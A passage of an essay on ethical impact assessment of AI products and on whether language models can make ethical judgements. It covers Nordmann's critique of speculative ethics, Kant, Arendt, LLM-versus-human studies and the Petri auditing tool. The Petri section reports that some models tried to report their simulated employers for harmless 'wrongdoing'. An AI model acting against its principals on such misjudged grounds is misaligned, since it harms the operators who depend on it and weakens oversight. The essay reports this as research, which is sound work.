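Another argument is that some of these questions make no sense because people cannot coherently imagine being a different kind of creature. That argument has little bearing on impact assessments, where the people harmed are ordinary patients and job applicants. Nordmann also does not object to thought experiments, and holds that philosophers learn from far-fetched cases because they take them seriously without believing them. The Writers Room would meet that condition.

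The critique does not apply directly to most AI products either. Software that reads moods from faces already exists, so the first "if" is settled. But a harm scenario contains smaller ones. In the earlier example with invented figures, the software wrongly reassured the therapist in 30% of crises, and in a quarter of those the therapist would otherwise have noticed. Suppose that one in five of these patients then quits therapy:

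0.30 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.015

The whole story would then happen in 1.5% of crises, or three times a year at that clinic. Three patients a year may well be enough to act on, but the story presents each step as something that simply happens, so a reader cannot tell whether the number is three, thirty or none.

The weakest point in Nordmann's argument is the assumption that people can tell in advance which futures are incredible. Nordmann gives the example of a 2006 essay in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody could rule out human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 and that people should therefore consider the possibility. Nordmann called the prospect incredible and recommended looking for better information about current research. Few people who work on AI would call it incredible now. One bad example does not refute the argument, but it shows that people who set aside whatever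 seems far-fetched to them may lose years in which they could have prepared.

### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache argued in 2008 that people should direct their attention to whatever matters most, rather than ask whether a scenario is speculative. If ethicists avoided speculation, Roache thought, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their work was heading, and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. An unlikely outcome can deserve preparation if it would be terrible enough.

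Cost-benefit analysis weights each possible harm by its probability. This principle is hard to reject, but applying it to speculative scenarios is difficult because nobody can say which probability is right. A one-in-a-thousand chance of harming 100,000 people means 100 expected victims, which is worse than certain harm to 50. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected number falls to 10, and the certain harm is worse.

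Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, accept that ethics needs hypothetical cases, but they complain that ethicists had responded to the demand for work on nanotechnology with an "over-supply of speculative ethics". Some defenders of speculation had argued that raising an irrelevant concern does less harm than being unprepared for a real one. Nordmann and Rip answer that this ignores opportunity costs, meaning the value of whatever else people could have done with the time. For instance, ethicists had paid little attention to the remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals. They also note that few people had any incentive to check whether the predictions were sound.

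The later paper *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can bring out neglected values, reframe an issue, and raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Johnson and Romanis add that imagining a future technology in today's society can make an existing injustice easier to see. They discuss a scenario about artificial placentas in which white women choose how much risk to take in becoming parents, while black women are forced to have their pregnancies continued outside the body. The technology cannot yet replace pregnancy, but the scenario draws attention to current racism in maternity care. They also ask scholars to be clear about the purpose of their speculation and to avoid treating any technology as inevitable.

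Armin Grunwald, who studies technology assessment, takes a middle position. He agrees that speculation has a place if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he classes it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. This seems right for a company deciding whether to release a product. The company can use a speculative scenario to choose what to investigate, but the scenario is a poor basis for the decision until someone has investigated it.

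A similar argument about AI has since led to a rough test of the claim that concern is scarce. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* asks in reply why people should not care about both. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none.

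Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. A review of the wider debate, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk (2025)*, also concludes that attention to current harms has held steady or grown.

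These findings count against the idea that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)* points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Rating a second risk in a survey takes a few seconds, but an assessor who spends an afternoon on one scenario cannot spend that time on another.

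### Cheap scenarios and recorded incidents

When Nordmann was writing, someone had to think up each scenario and write it down. A language model does most of that work, but people still have to read and check the scenarios. The matrix tool AHA! produced 288 harms for three stakeholders. At two minutes each, an assessor would need more than nine and a half hours to review them. Most of the researchers in the survey mentioned earlier spent less than two hours on their impact statements, which would be enough time to review fewer than 60 harms at that rate.

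Machine generation could also ease the problem, since a team could use the time saved on writing for the checks that Nordmann and Rip found missing. A model asked about an existing product will also tend to describe everyday harms, such as a missed diagnosis, whereas participants in the nanotechnology debate kept returning to immortality. The problem gets worse if teams produce more scenarios without spending more time checking them, which is likely wherever assessment is a formality.

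When a person describes exactly how a therapy session went wrong, the detail is some evidence that they have seen such sessions or researched them. But a model can easily add a stress score of 7.3 and a tense jaw to any story. Readers who treat such detail as a sign of knowledge will more easily forget that the story is hypothetical.

One response is to tie scenarios to recorded incidents, as some of the tools in the previous section do. An incident shows that a kind of harm can happen, which most speculation cannot do. But applying it to a new product still involves a guess. To judge whether the chatbot leak described earlier could happen with the therapy software, for example, an assessor would still need to know how the software's developers store recordings. Recorded incidents also do not show how often a harm occurs, since nobody knows how many similar products caused no trouble.

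Incident records also have the gaps described earlier, and a team that relied on them alone would in effect be following a strategy Nordmann describes: waiting for problems to appear before discussing them. This worked tolerably well for the toxicity of nanoparticles, which led to a useful debate about risk once the scientific questions arose. With a product already in use, the team would have to wait until someone was harmed.

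Incidents are therefore more useful for labelling scenarios than for filtering them. An assessor could mark whether the harm in each scenario has happened with this product, has happened with a similar one, follows from a test result, or is so far only imagined. This would meet Grunwald's condition and show the team where to look for evidence first. Deciding which harms are acceptable would still take judgement, because a well-documented harm may be trivial and an imagined one may be reason enough to stop.

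### What judgement involves

Ethical judgement ends in a verdict that one can support with reasons. Three philosophers help explain why even a complete list of harms does not amount to such a judgement.

Immanuel Kant defined judgement as the ability to think of a particular thing as falling under something general, such as a rule. *Thinking the particular as contained under the universal (2006)* quotes his distinction between two forms of it. Judgement is "determining" when the rule is given and one only has to decide whether the case falls under it, and "reflecting" when only the case is given and one has to find the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology*, the earlier *Critique of Pure Reason* discusses only the ability to bring things under rules, and the *Critique of Judgment* adds the reflecting role.

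Suppose the clinic has a rule against any tool that shares patients' data with outsiders. An assessor can mark the harms on a list that break the rule. This is determining judgement, and it can be hard. Kant observed that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still go wrong in applying them. Further rules for applying the first ones would not solve the problem, since someone would have to apply those too.

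The student's story calls for reflecting judgement, because the clinic has no rule that covers it. The assessor might at first classify the problem as an inaccurate score, but it may be that the therapist stopped paying attention to the patient once there was a score to look at. That suggests a new principle, that a tool should not give clinicians a reason to stop paying attention to patients. The principle would also count against a tool that was usually right, and it might apply to products that have nothing to do with faces. A list of scenarios could include the story without this principle. Kant used reflecting judgement mainly to explain how people judge beauty and living things, so applying it to ethical decisions goes beyond what he wrote.

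The political theorist Hannah Arendt similarly argued, in lectures on Kant's political philosophy, that his account of how people judge beauty was also the best account of how they judge public affairs. On this account, a person judges well by "placing [oneself] at the standpoint of others" (quoted in Amor Mundi's *The Courage of Judgment*, 2013). Champlin's *Enlarged Thought in Arendt and Kant* (2016) cites her view that the more standpoints a person can move between, the more general their thinking becomes. Fazekas (2024) argues that Arendt found this lacking in Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, which does not guarantee that a judgement takes other people's views into account.

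For Arendt, a person who judges thinks the matter through from other people's standpoints and then reaches a view of their own, which is different from adding up opinions or adopting someone else's feelings. A list of harms sorted by stakeholder shows an assessor which positions to consider: the patient, the therapist, the relative who gets a phone call. Reading each row and ticking it off would not count as judging. *Re-thinking Judgment and Opinion as Political Speech in Hannah Arendt’s Political Thought* argues that judgement for Arendt is also something a person says in front of others, who can then respond. On this interpretation, a conclusion that the assessor kept private would not count as judging either.

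An obvious weakness of Arendt's account is that people can imagine other standpoints badly. Klassen and Fiesler interviewed an instructor who, while working as a designer, had watched colleagues almost always imagine the typical user as a middle-class white person. An assessor could likewise try to imagine twenty standpoints and imagine much the same person in each.

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith contrasts judgement with "reckoning" in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Reckoning is calculation in a broad sense, including sorting, matching and inferring, and computers are extremely good at it. Judgement, for Smith, is careful thought that comes with a commitment to the world and to acting responsibly in it. Someone who judges cares whether a description is true and will give it up if it is not.

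An assessor who deletes duplicates from a list of harms and sorts the rest is reckoning. If the assessor then stops at the row about relatives and rings the clinic to ask whether family members are ever in the room during video calls, they are treating the list as claims about real people and are willing to find it wrong. A bored official filling in a form is also only reckoning, so Smith's distinction does not simply separate people from machines. Smith also includes ethical commitment in the meaning of judgement, which makes judgement difficult to test for. The next section discusses whether a language model could have judgement in any of these senses.

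### Hard cases

The distinction between speculation and judgement is clear enough for a bare list of harms, but less clear for some of what tools and teams produce in practice.

A spreadsheet can rank harms once someone has chosen the severity scores and the formula. The judgement lies in those choices, although the ranked list itself looks like a judgement because it puts some harms above others. Suppose that missed crises score 5 out of 5 for severity and affect 15 patients a year, while false alarms in medical records score 2 and affect 300. Missed crises come first if the assessor ranks by severity alone, but false alarms come first, by 600 to 75, if the assessor multiplies severity by the number of patients. A team that accepts a tool's default ranking has accepted somebody else's choice of scores and formula, probably without noticing.

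Even a well-chosen ranking of harms does not settle whether using the tool is ethical. The harm at the top may be acceptable if the tool prevents many more harms of the same kind, while one near the bottom, such as analysing patients' faces without their consent, may be wrong whatever the benefit.

A second case is a story in which the plot already makes one person responsible. Zhao and colleagues' method fixes the path to failure in advance. For example, a student smiles out of politeness and a therapist trusts the low score. Readers will naturally blame the therapist, and may recommend better training. But the same events fit other plots. Perhaps the company's sales staff told the clinic that a low score meant the patient was safe, which points towards changing how the company sells the product. Or perhaps the clinic booked its therapists so tightly that they had no time to question a score,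 which points towards hiring more therapists.

All three versions could be true at once. Choosing one means deciding which person's conduct was improper and whose was just part of the background, which is partly a moral decision. If a model makes the choice, it still shapes what readers think of, even though the output is supposed to be raw material for their own reflection. A team could ask for several stories about the same harm, each with a different path to failure, and compare them.

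The choice of stakeholders can have an even larger effect. In the invented clinic, the software caused 15 missed crises a year and prevented 40. If the assessment has a single row for patients, the result is 25 fewer missed crises, and the software looks like a clear improvement. Now suppose that the assessor gives teenagers and people speaking a second language a row of their own, and that they account for 12 of the 15 and only 4 of the 40:

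| Patients | Crises missed because of the software | Crises caught because of the software | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers and second-language speakers | 12 | 4 | 8 more missed |
| All others | 3 | 36 | 33 fewer missed |
| Total | 15 | 40 | 25 fewer missed |

The totals are the same, but the software now makes things worse for the group the clinic may already find hardest to help. Someone could still defend using it, perhaps with a rule that therapists ignore the score for these patients. With a single row, nobody would have seen the harm to this group or known that using the software needed a defence.

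People make such choices without meaning to. Klassen and Fiesler noticed that none of the episodes the instructors described dealt with race, although several dealt with gender, and most of the instructors said that few of their students were Black, Indigenous or other people of colour. Four years later, in *Putting the "Black" in Black Mirror*, Klassen, Mendy and Fiesler (2026) ran the same exercise with Black women and femmes (people whose gender expression is feminine). Their episodes dealt with survival, resistance and repurposed technology. The comparison is loose, because the groups differed in more than race and the second attended a research workshop rather than a class. It still gives reviewers a reason to ask, before reading the harms, who or what drew up the list of stakeholders, because they can't tell from the finished list alone which stakeholders are missing.

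## Whether a language model could make the judgement itself

People often defend human control of ethical evaluation on the grounds that people are better at it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ethical evaluation requires noticing what matters among unsorted facts, and weighing it soundly.
2. Language models do this worse than people.
3. Where mistakes can seriously harm someone, the work should go to whoever does it best.
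4. People should therefore do it.

This argument from competence depends on evidence, and its second premise may be true of one year's models and false of the next. Experiments can test whether a model applies rules to cases, finds a principle where nobody has supplied one, or describes other people's standpoints accurately, which covers much of what Kant and Arendt meant by judgement. They can't easily test for the commitment to the world that Smith requires. In *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses*, Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj (2025) call it a category mistake to attribute ethical values to a language model, which has no goals of its own. They ask instead whether its analysis is useful, and most of the experiments in this section take a similar approach.

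### People and models on the same case

Hey and colleagues used a real research proposal about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products on YouTube and TikTok. The plan was to collect such videos automatically and study how their language had changed since 2020. Two ethicists with doctorates in philosophy each reviewed the roughly 1,700-word proposal. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, each reviewed it five times under nearly the same instructions.

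The two ethicists raised 12 issues between them but had only three in common: privacy, the vulnerability of the children, and distortions in the data. All ten model reports included these three. Together, the model reports covered 10 of the 12 issues and added data security, the plan for sharing results, and conflicts of interest. They omitted the environmental impact of the AI tools and whether a study of public videos counts as research on human subjects. The second omission is serious because the answer determines which rules apply, though one of the ethicists also missed this issue.

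The models raised an average of 7.6 issues per report, while one ethicist raised five and the other ten. Hey and colleagues warn that a longer list does not make a better review. They suspect that the models so often raised eight issues because of the usual length of a chatbot's answer, not because of anything in the proposal. The two models also missed different issues. All five GPT-4o reports discussed bias in the selection of subjects, but none of the Claude reports did.

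The instructions made the task easier by listing categories that a reviewer might consider, including informed consent, privacy and vulnerable populations. These cover three of the four issues that every model report raised. The ethicists had almost the same list, so the comparison was fair, but it shows little about what the models would have noticed without one. The comparison also covered only one proposal, and nobody rated the reports blind to their authorship.

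Rousi, Mäkitalo and colleagues (2024), in *GPT versus Humans*, found a larger difference. Eleven experts in two workshops discussed what could go wrong when robots in a home cooperate using language models. The example was a household that has two robot vacuum cleaners of one brand and then buys a robot arm from another. The experts worried that companies would design robots to block a competitor's machines or feed them false information, and that robots might communicate in ways the owners could not follow. Two teams of three GPT-3.5 agents discussed robot ethics separately and produced 103 ideas, mostly on established themes such as privacy, bias, accountability and transparency. They also raised over-dependence on technology, which the experts had not.

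The agents may have given general answers because they were asked a general question. Their brief was to "build a team of large language model agents cooperating". They never received the household example, and the brief did not mention a home or competing brands. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by the time the study appeared. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the experts understood corporate motives and the models only repeated published guidelines.

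The study behind the matrix tool *ECHO* could have provided a better comparison, because 251 students and ChatGPT-4 chose harms from the same list for the same scenarios. However, the researchers pooled the answers, so the results don't show whether the model and the students agreed. They do show that people make mistakes on this task too, since some respondents chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence, even though the students had attended an hour's lecture on the concepts.

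### Noticing what matters

The argument's first premise is about unsorted facts, but most tests of moral reasoning present facts that somebody has already sorted. In a test question about the mood-reading software, a suicidal student might receive a low score that the therapist trusts, and the model has to judge whether the therapist acted wrongly. A real assessor might have a forty-page product file that covers prices, camera settings and installation, with a sentence on page 31 saying that the score appears on the screen before the patient has spoken. The assessor has to realise that this sentence matters, because a therapist who sees the score first may listen differently.

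Philosophers call the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation moral sensitivity. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) reviewed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Only one gave models a raw stream of information from which to pick out what mattered, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed to know more before judging. Snoswell and colleagues compare the usual method to "doing 99% of the work on behalf of the model" and then testing it on the rest. The point also applies to matrix tools such as AHA!, which give the model a stakeholder and a fault.

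*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same research group, measured how much difference the sorting makes. In the first of two experiments, six models and 22 members of the public responded to 12 short moral scenarios from published research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each mattered, reached a conclusion, and identified what further information would be useful. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five points.

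For the second experiment, the researchers took unpublished stories and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, so the wording gave fewer hints about what was important. A moral philosopher chose the best 12. This time, professional philosophers also wrote answers, and 586 people compared the answers.

The researchers analysed the choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source of answers a score based on how often people preferred it. If the score of the public's answers is set to zero and a language model's score is β, the chance that a reader prefers the language model's answer is:

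1 / (1 + e^(−β))

A score of 0.33 therefore means a 58% chance, and a score of −0.35 means a 41% chance. The table converts the scores for identifying morally relevant features. "Level" means the difference from the public was not statistically significant.

| Model | Published scenarios | New scenarios with fewer cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | Level |
| o1 | 56% | Level |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
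| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Level | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | Level | Level |

On the published scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five points. On the new scenarios, three models were worse than the public at identifying what mattered, and two of these were also worse at weighting it. The models still did as well as the public at explaining their reasons and drawing conclusions. Gemini 1.5 Flash was better than the public at identifying what further information it needed.

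This is the best evidence for the argument's second premise, but it supports only a weak version. Half of the models did as well as the public even on the new scenarios, so the weakness was not common to all language models. The comparison also favoured people, because Kilov and colleagues used the best of several human answers to each scenario but the first answer from each language model. The human results therefore do not show how well one busy manager would assess a product for a clinic.

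The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the five points. Perhaps ordinary people are good at noticing what matters in everyday conflicts like those in the scenarios. Or perhaps the readers, who were not philosophers, could not recognise a more expert answer. In that case the experiment would also be a poor way to detect a language model that reasoned better than most people.

### Verdicts that depend on wording

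A sound judgement should not change because of something morally irrelevant. Oh and Demberg (2025) tested whether language models meet this standard in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it will kill one of two groups. The groups may differ in age, number, sex or whether they were crossing legally. Kazuhiro Takemoto had earlier put such dilemmas to several models and concluded that they largely shared people's preferences, such as saving humans over pets.

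Oh and Demberg first reproduced the results for Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. They then relabelled the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and the model's choices changed, often to the opposite preference. Swapping the two labels also changed its choices. In the original dilemmas, certain kinds of people appeared more often under one label than the other, so a model that tended to choose "Case 1" could seem to prefer, say, the young. When Oh and Demberg balanced the labels, some of the apparent moral preferences disappeared and the choices looked random.

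The models did well on questions where no values conflicted, however the questions were worded. Their answers varied with the wording when considerations conflicted, which is where an assessor would most want help. People's survey answers also vary with the order and wording of questions, but Oh and Demberg cite research in which models reacted to typing errors and similar changes that people ignore.

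An assessor can easily check for this problem by asking a model whether the therapy software is acceptable, then asking again with the options reversed, the labels changed and the facts in a different order. If the verdict changes, the assessor should disregard it. If it stays the same, the model has passed a minimum test, but the verdict may still be wrong.

None of these experiments included a model released after early 2025, so they do not establish that the weaknesses persist in the models of 2026. There is reason to expect improvement, since newer models routinely work through long files of mostly irrelevant content, and developers can train models on reworded versions of the same question. However, Oh and Demberg cite work in which larger models were still sensitive to formatting, and finding the line that causes a software fault is a different task from finding the line that would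 trouble a patient. Anyone who relies on the argument from competence today would need to repeat the tests with current models, using the older results mainly as a guide to what to test.

### The case for the models

There is also strong evidence that a language model could make the judgement itself. In a 2025 experiment by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Snoswell and colleagues found seven papers that put models through some version of a moral Turing test, in which people judge moral answers without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. Several reported that the models' answers were as good as people's or better.

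Supporters of automation can also point out that the alternative to a model is usually a project manager with little training and less than two hours to spare, not a philosopher. A model can read the whole product file, has no manager to please, and is cheap enough to run many times. It could raise the concern about teenagers and face-swapping that the junior researcher in the earlier interviews kept quiet about. If the third premise says that the work should go to whoever does it best, the model should be compared with the people who would otherwise do it.

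Models have improved quickly at mathematics, programming and scientific research, including at tasks that people used to describe as matters of judgement. Someone who argued in 2023 that a model could never choose a promising line of research would now have to withdraw the claim. The claim that a model could never make ethical judgements might also prove wrong within a few years.

These points considerably weaken the second premise, but the ratings of moral advice have two limitations as evidence about impact assessment. People who write to an advice column have already decided which facts to mention, so their letters are the kind of ready-made dilemma that models handle well. Readers may also prefer an answer because of its style. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced their own results, and suggest that future experiments have a model rewrite the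 human answers so that all the answers sound alike.

The comparison with mathematics and programming is also limited. Computers can check proofs and test programs, which lets developers train a model through millions of attempts, but no comparable check can confirm that a clinic was right to reject a product. As a partial substitute, Snoswell and colleagues propose collecting many examples of good moral reasoning under different moral theories, training a model to recognise it, and using that model to train others. They expect this to work because judging an answer is generally easier than producing one. It might, but people would first have to decide which examples were good.

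### Agreement as a yardstick

Most researchers deal with the lack of a check by comparing models with people. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, 52 scored models against a reference answer, which often came from experts or crowd workers. This comparison is reasonable for easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to poison a neighbour's dog. People disagree on harder questions, often reasonably, so a model that departs from the reference answer is not necessarily wrong.

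Human judges disagreed in the studies themselves. The two ethicists who read the Sephora proposal had three of 12 issues in common. Human raters also agreed little in a study of Farsight, a tool that suggests possible harms to developers. In the two experiments by Kilov and colleagues, an average of 72% and 73% of readers sided with the majority on which answer was better. The majority always includes at least half of the readers, so even tossing coins would give a little over 60% with about ten readers per comparison.

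Taking a majority vote does not solve the problem, because the votes of consistent people can add up to an inconsistent position. Suppose that three assessors consider the therapy software, and that the only possible reason for rejecting it is that it leaves a vulnerable group worse off:

| Assessor | Does it leave a vulnerable group worse off? | Would that be reason enough to reject it? | Should the clinic reject it? |
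|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each assessor's answers are consistent, the majority answers contradict one another. A test that used the majority answers as its key would give full marks to a model that contradicted itself and mark down a model that reasoned as the first assessor did.

Scoring by similarity to an expert's text has further problems. In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 51 cases from a research ethics website, and compared their answers with an expert's opinion on each case. They combined four measures of similarity into one score. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.45 out of 1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest, at 0.41. Non-experts did worse than the models on measures of shared wording, but about as well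 on a measure of similar meaning.

One of the four measures, Damerau–Levenshtein distance, counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. The distance between "the researcher should disclose the payment" and "the researcher should not disclose the payment" is therefore very small, while a paragraph that recommends disclosure in different words is far from both. Du and colleagues gave this measure only 8% of the weight and gave similarity of meaning over half. But even under a perfect measure of meaning, a model would score lower for making a good point that the expert had missed. The researchers had also used language models to reorganise the experts' opinions into a standard format, which may have made those opinions more like the models' answers than like the non-experts'.

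Snoswell and colleagues would rather ask whether a model is reasonable in the way citizens expect one another to be. A reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Only 10 of the 69 papers checked whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range. None checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict. This matters to an assessor because a reason that played no part in one decision does not help predict the next.

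This standard is an improvement, although someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends. It also applies to human assessors, who may give tidy reasons for a decision they actually made because of a deadline.

### When one model audits another

Automated auditing already hands some of this work to models. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, tests how AI models behave in difficult situations. The process has five steps:

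1. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, for example one in which a model working for a company finds evidence of fraud.
2. An "auditor" model turns the description into a simulated conversation. It plays the user, invents documents and tool results, and adapts to the replies.
3. The model under test responds as if the situation were real.
4. A "judge" model reads the transcript and scores it for qualities such as deception or flattery.
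5. Researchers read the transcripts that the scores pick out and decide what they mean.

Of the four tasks in an ethical evaluation, the auditor model does some of the imagining and the judge model does some of the rating. People write the initial descriptions, choose and define the qualities to score, read a selection of transcripts, and decide whether to release the model. Most of the value judgements are in those choices. A judge model can apply a definition of deception to thousands of transcripts, but someone has to decide first whether a polite evasion counts as deception.

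In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, on 14 models, some models tried to report their simulated employer for "wrongdoing" that was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. They seem to have reacted to the scenario's resemblance to a scandal and overlooked that nobody was being hurt. These models were newer than those that Kilov and colleagues tested, so some models still had difficulty telling what was morally relevant in late 2025. A person had to recognise that the reports were absurd, though a better judge model might have flagged them.

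Judge models favour some kinds of answer over others. In the robot study, another GPT-3.5 agent compared the two teams and chose the one that had talked for 15 rounds over the one that had talked for five, praising its more specific suggestions. When Rousi and colleagues gave one team a narrower brief, the judge always chose the other team for being more comprehensive. A judge like that would rank a long list of general harms above a short account of the one that mattered. Newer judge models are likely to be better, but evaluators can only find out by comparing the models' scores with their own judgements.

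Reading only the transcripts that the judge flags would not reveal what it misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge flags 40 of 1,000 conversations between simulated patients and a mental health chatbot. Staff read all 40, and also 100 chosen at random from the other 960. If they find two serious failures among the 100, they can estimate that the judge missed about 19 in total:

960 × 2/100 ≈ 19

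Two cases give only a rough estimate, but it is enough for the team to see that they can't rely on the judge's approval alone. Getting the estimate means reading an extra 100 transcripts, which automation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Petri examines what a model says and does in a simulation. Like the laboratory test in the clinic example, it cannot show how people would act on the output.

### How much of the argument survives

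Some language models of 2025 appeared to be worse than people at picking out what matters when nobody had pointed it out, and some appeared to give verdicts that changed with irrelevant wording. These claims had better support than the general claim that language models judge worse than people, which was already doubtful. These weaknesses are reasons to have a person read the original file instead of a model's summary, and to test any model before relying on its verdicts. They may disappear as models improve, and a team could check by running the same tests on a new model.

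Once the second premise is in doubt, the third also counts against the conclusion. If people should judge because they judge best, then a model that judged better should replace them. Anyone who still objects needs a reason other than skill, such as the need for someone to be accountable to the people affected.

Even if a very capable model became a better judge than people, it would be hard for them to know that it had. People can check its verdicts against their own when they agree with each other, but when they disagree, a model that sides with one group will seem wise to that group and mistaken to the other. A record of sound reasons and consistent verdicts would justify a good deal of trust, but people would need the same skill they were handing over to the model to tell its good reasons from its bad ones.

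## Responsibility and the standing of the people affected

Even if a model judged the mood-reading software as soundly as the best human assessors, there would still be reasons not to leave the verdict to it. Nobody can penalise a model for a bad decision. Predicting what patients would say does not give them a part in the decision. The model's judgements may also reflect the blind spots or interests of the industry whose product it is assessing.

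### Someone has to answer for the verdict

The argument from accountability runs as follows:

1. When a decision may seriously harm people, someone has to answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision means explaining it to people who can question it, and facing consequences if it was wrong.
3. A language model cannot face consequences.
4. A person or an organisation therefore has to answer for the verdict, even if a model reached it.

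For the second premise, Metcalf and colleagues draw on Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. In Bovens's account, an "actor" describes a system and its effects, and a "forum" questions the description, judges it and can impose consequences. The clinic using the therapy software would be the actor, and the forum might be a health regulator that could stop the clinic from using it.

A model has no licence, money or career to lose, though it can explain a verdict on request, perhaps better than a tired manager would. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, which may prevent the next mistake but does not compensate the student who quit therapy.

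Someone must take responsibility for the model's verdict, but that person need not have reached it unaided. The clinic can answer for the verdict just as it answers for a laboratory's blood test. However, it can defend its reliance on a blood test by citing the test's error rate, which laboratories measure against known results. There is no known result for checking whether 15 missed crises a year are acceptable, so the clinic has to defend the reasons for the verdict. A director who can only pass on the model's explanation is in a weak position, especially as the stated reasons may have played no part in the verdict. The director would have to think the case through to answer the family's questions.

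In November 2026, AI leaders disagreed publicly about a much larger transfer of authority. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's head of AI and the head of OpenAI argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied favouring giving up human control, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task (Newsweek, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Ethical evaluation involves some of each, because drafting a list of harms is a task, while deciding which patients should bear a risk is closer to governing.

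A different objection is that human assessors are often unaccountable too. In 2018 Facebook hired a consultancy to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused it of a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultancy's report listed effects on rights such as security and privacy but did not mention the refugee crisis. Facebook removed accounts linked to the army, but no outside body could demand more. A company that judges its own conduct can also decide what the rules mean, and may reduce an assessment to a formality.

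This objection shows that having a human assessor is not enough, but it does not show that a model would be better. With a model, the forum would be just as weak and would have one fewer person to question. The remedy is a stronger forum, and even a forum without legal powers can help. The Gender Shades project, led by Joy Buolamwini, found that commercial face-analysis systems were least accurate for women with dark skin. The project had no authority over the companies, but a year after it publicly criticised their systems, those systems were significantly less biased than comparable systems it had not examined.

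### A claim to be heard

The people affected by a decision are more than a source of information about it. They also have standing, meaning a recognised claim to take part. The argument from standing can be put like this:

1. People have a claim to a say in decisions that may seriously harm them.
2. Having a say includes being able to raise one's own concerns, set conditions and refuse.
3. A simulated stakeholder may predict what people would say, but the people themselves have not raised, agreed to or refused anything.
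4. A simulation therefore cannot satisfy their claim, however accurate it is.

Predicting what people would agree to does not replace asking them, just as an opinion poll that predicted every vote correctly would not make an election unnecessary. Suppose a simulated patient would accept the therapy software only if therapists saw the score after the session. If the clinic adopts this rule because it seems a good idea, then drops it six months later, it has broken no promise to anyone. Real patients who had set the same condition could complain or withdraw their consent.

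Proposals to replace people with models are common in research and product design. Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, reviewed 16 of them, including three commercial products. Ten favoured substitution, five were mixed and one was critical. Fourteen mentioned speed, eight mentioned cost, eight aimed to include more kinds of people, and six aimed to protect participants from harm. One estimated that a model was about thirty times cheaper than workers on a crowdsourcing platform.

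Agnew and colleagues separate the practical problems from the ones they consider intrinsic. The practical problems are that models invent facts, reflect attitudes from the time of their training, represent minority opinions poorly, and cannot supply evidence such as reaction times or facial expressions. Agnew and colleagues accept that better models may overcome all of these.

The intrinsic problems concern power and understanding. Agnew and colleagues follow Sherry Arnstein, a theorist of public planning, who held that real participation gives power to people who lack it. Participants can opt out, withhold information, object and resist. If a model takes their place, they lose these powers and the developers gain control. Agnew and colleagues add that a model would not report wrongdoing to the authorities, though some models in Anthropic's trial of the auditing tool Petri have since tried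 to report their simulated employers. Even so, patients gain no power when a model complains on their behalf without their knowledge.

The argument about understanding uses the example of an alien who wanders into a laboratory and presses a button that registers a preference between two websites. The researcher cannot tell whether the alien preferred anything. Researchers can assume that a human participant experiences the situation much as they would, and they rely on this assumption to interpret the answer. This argument is weaker than the one about power, because an assessor may find a model's prediction useful without believing that the model has preferences.

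### How accurate simulated people are

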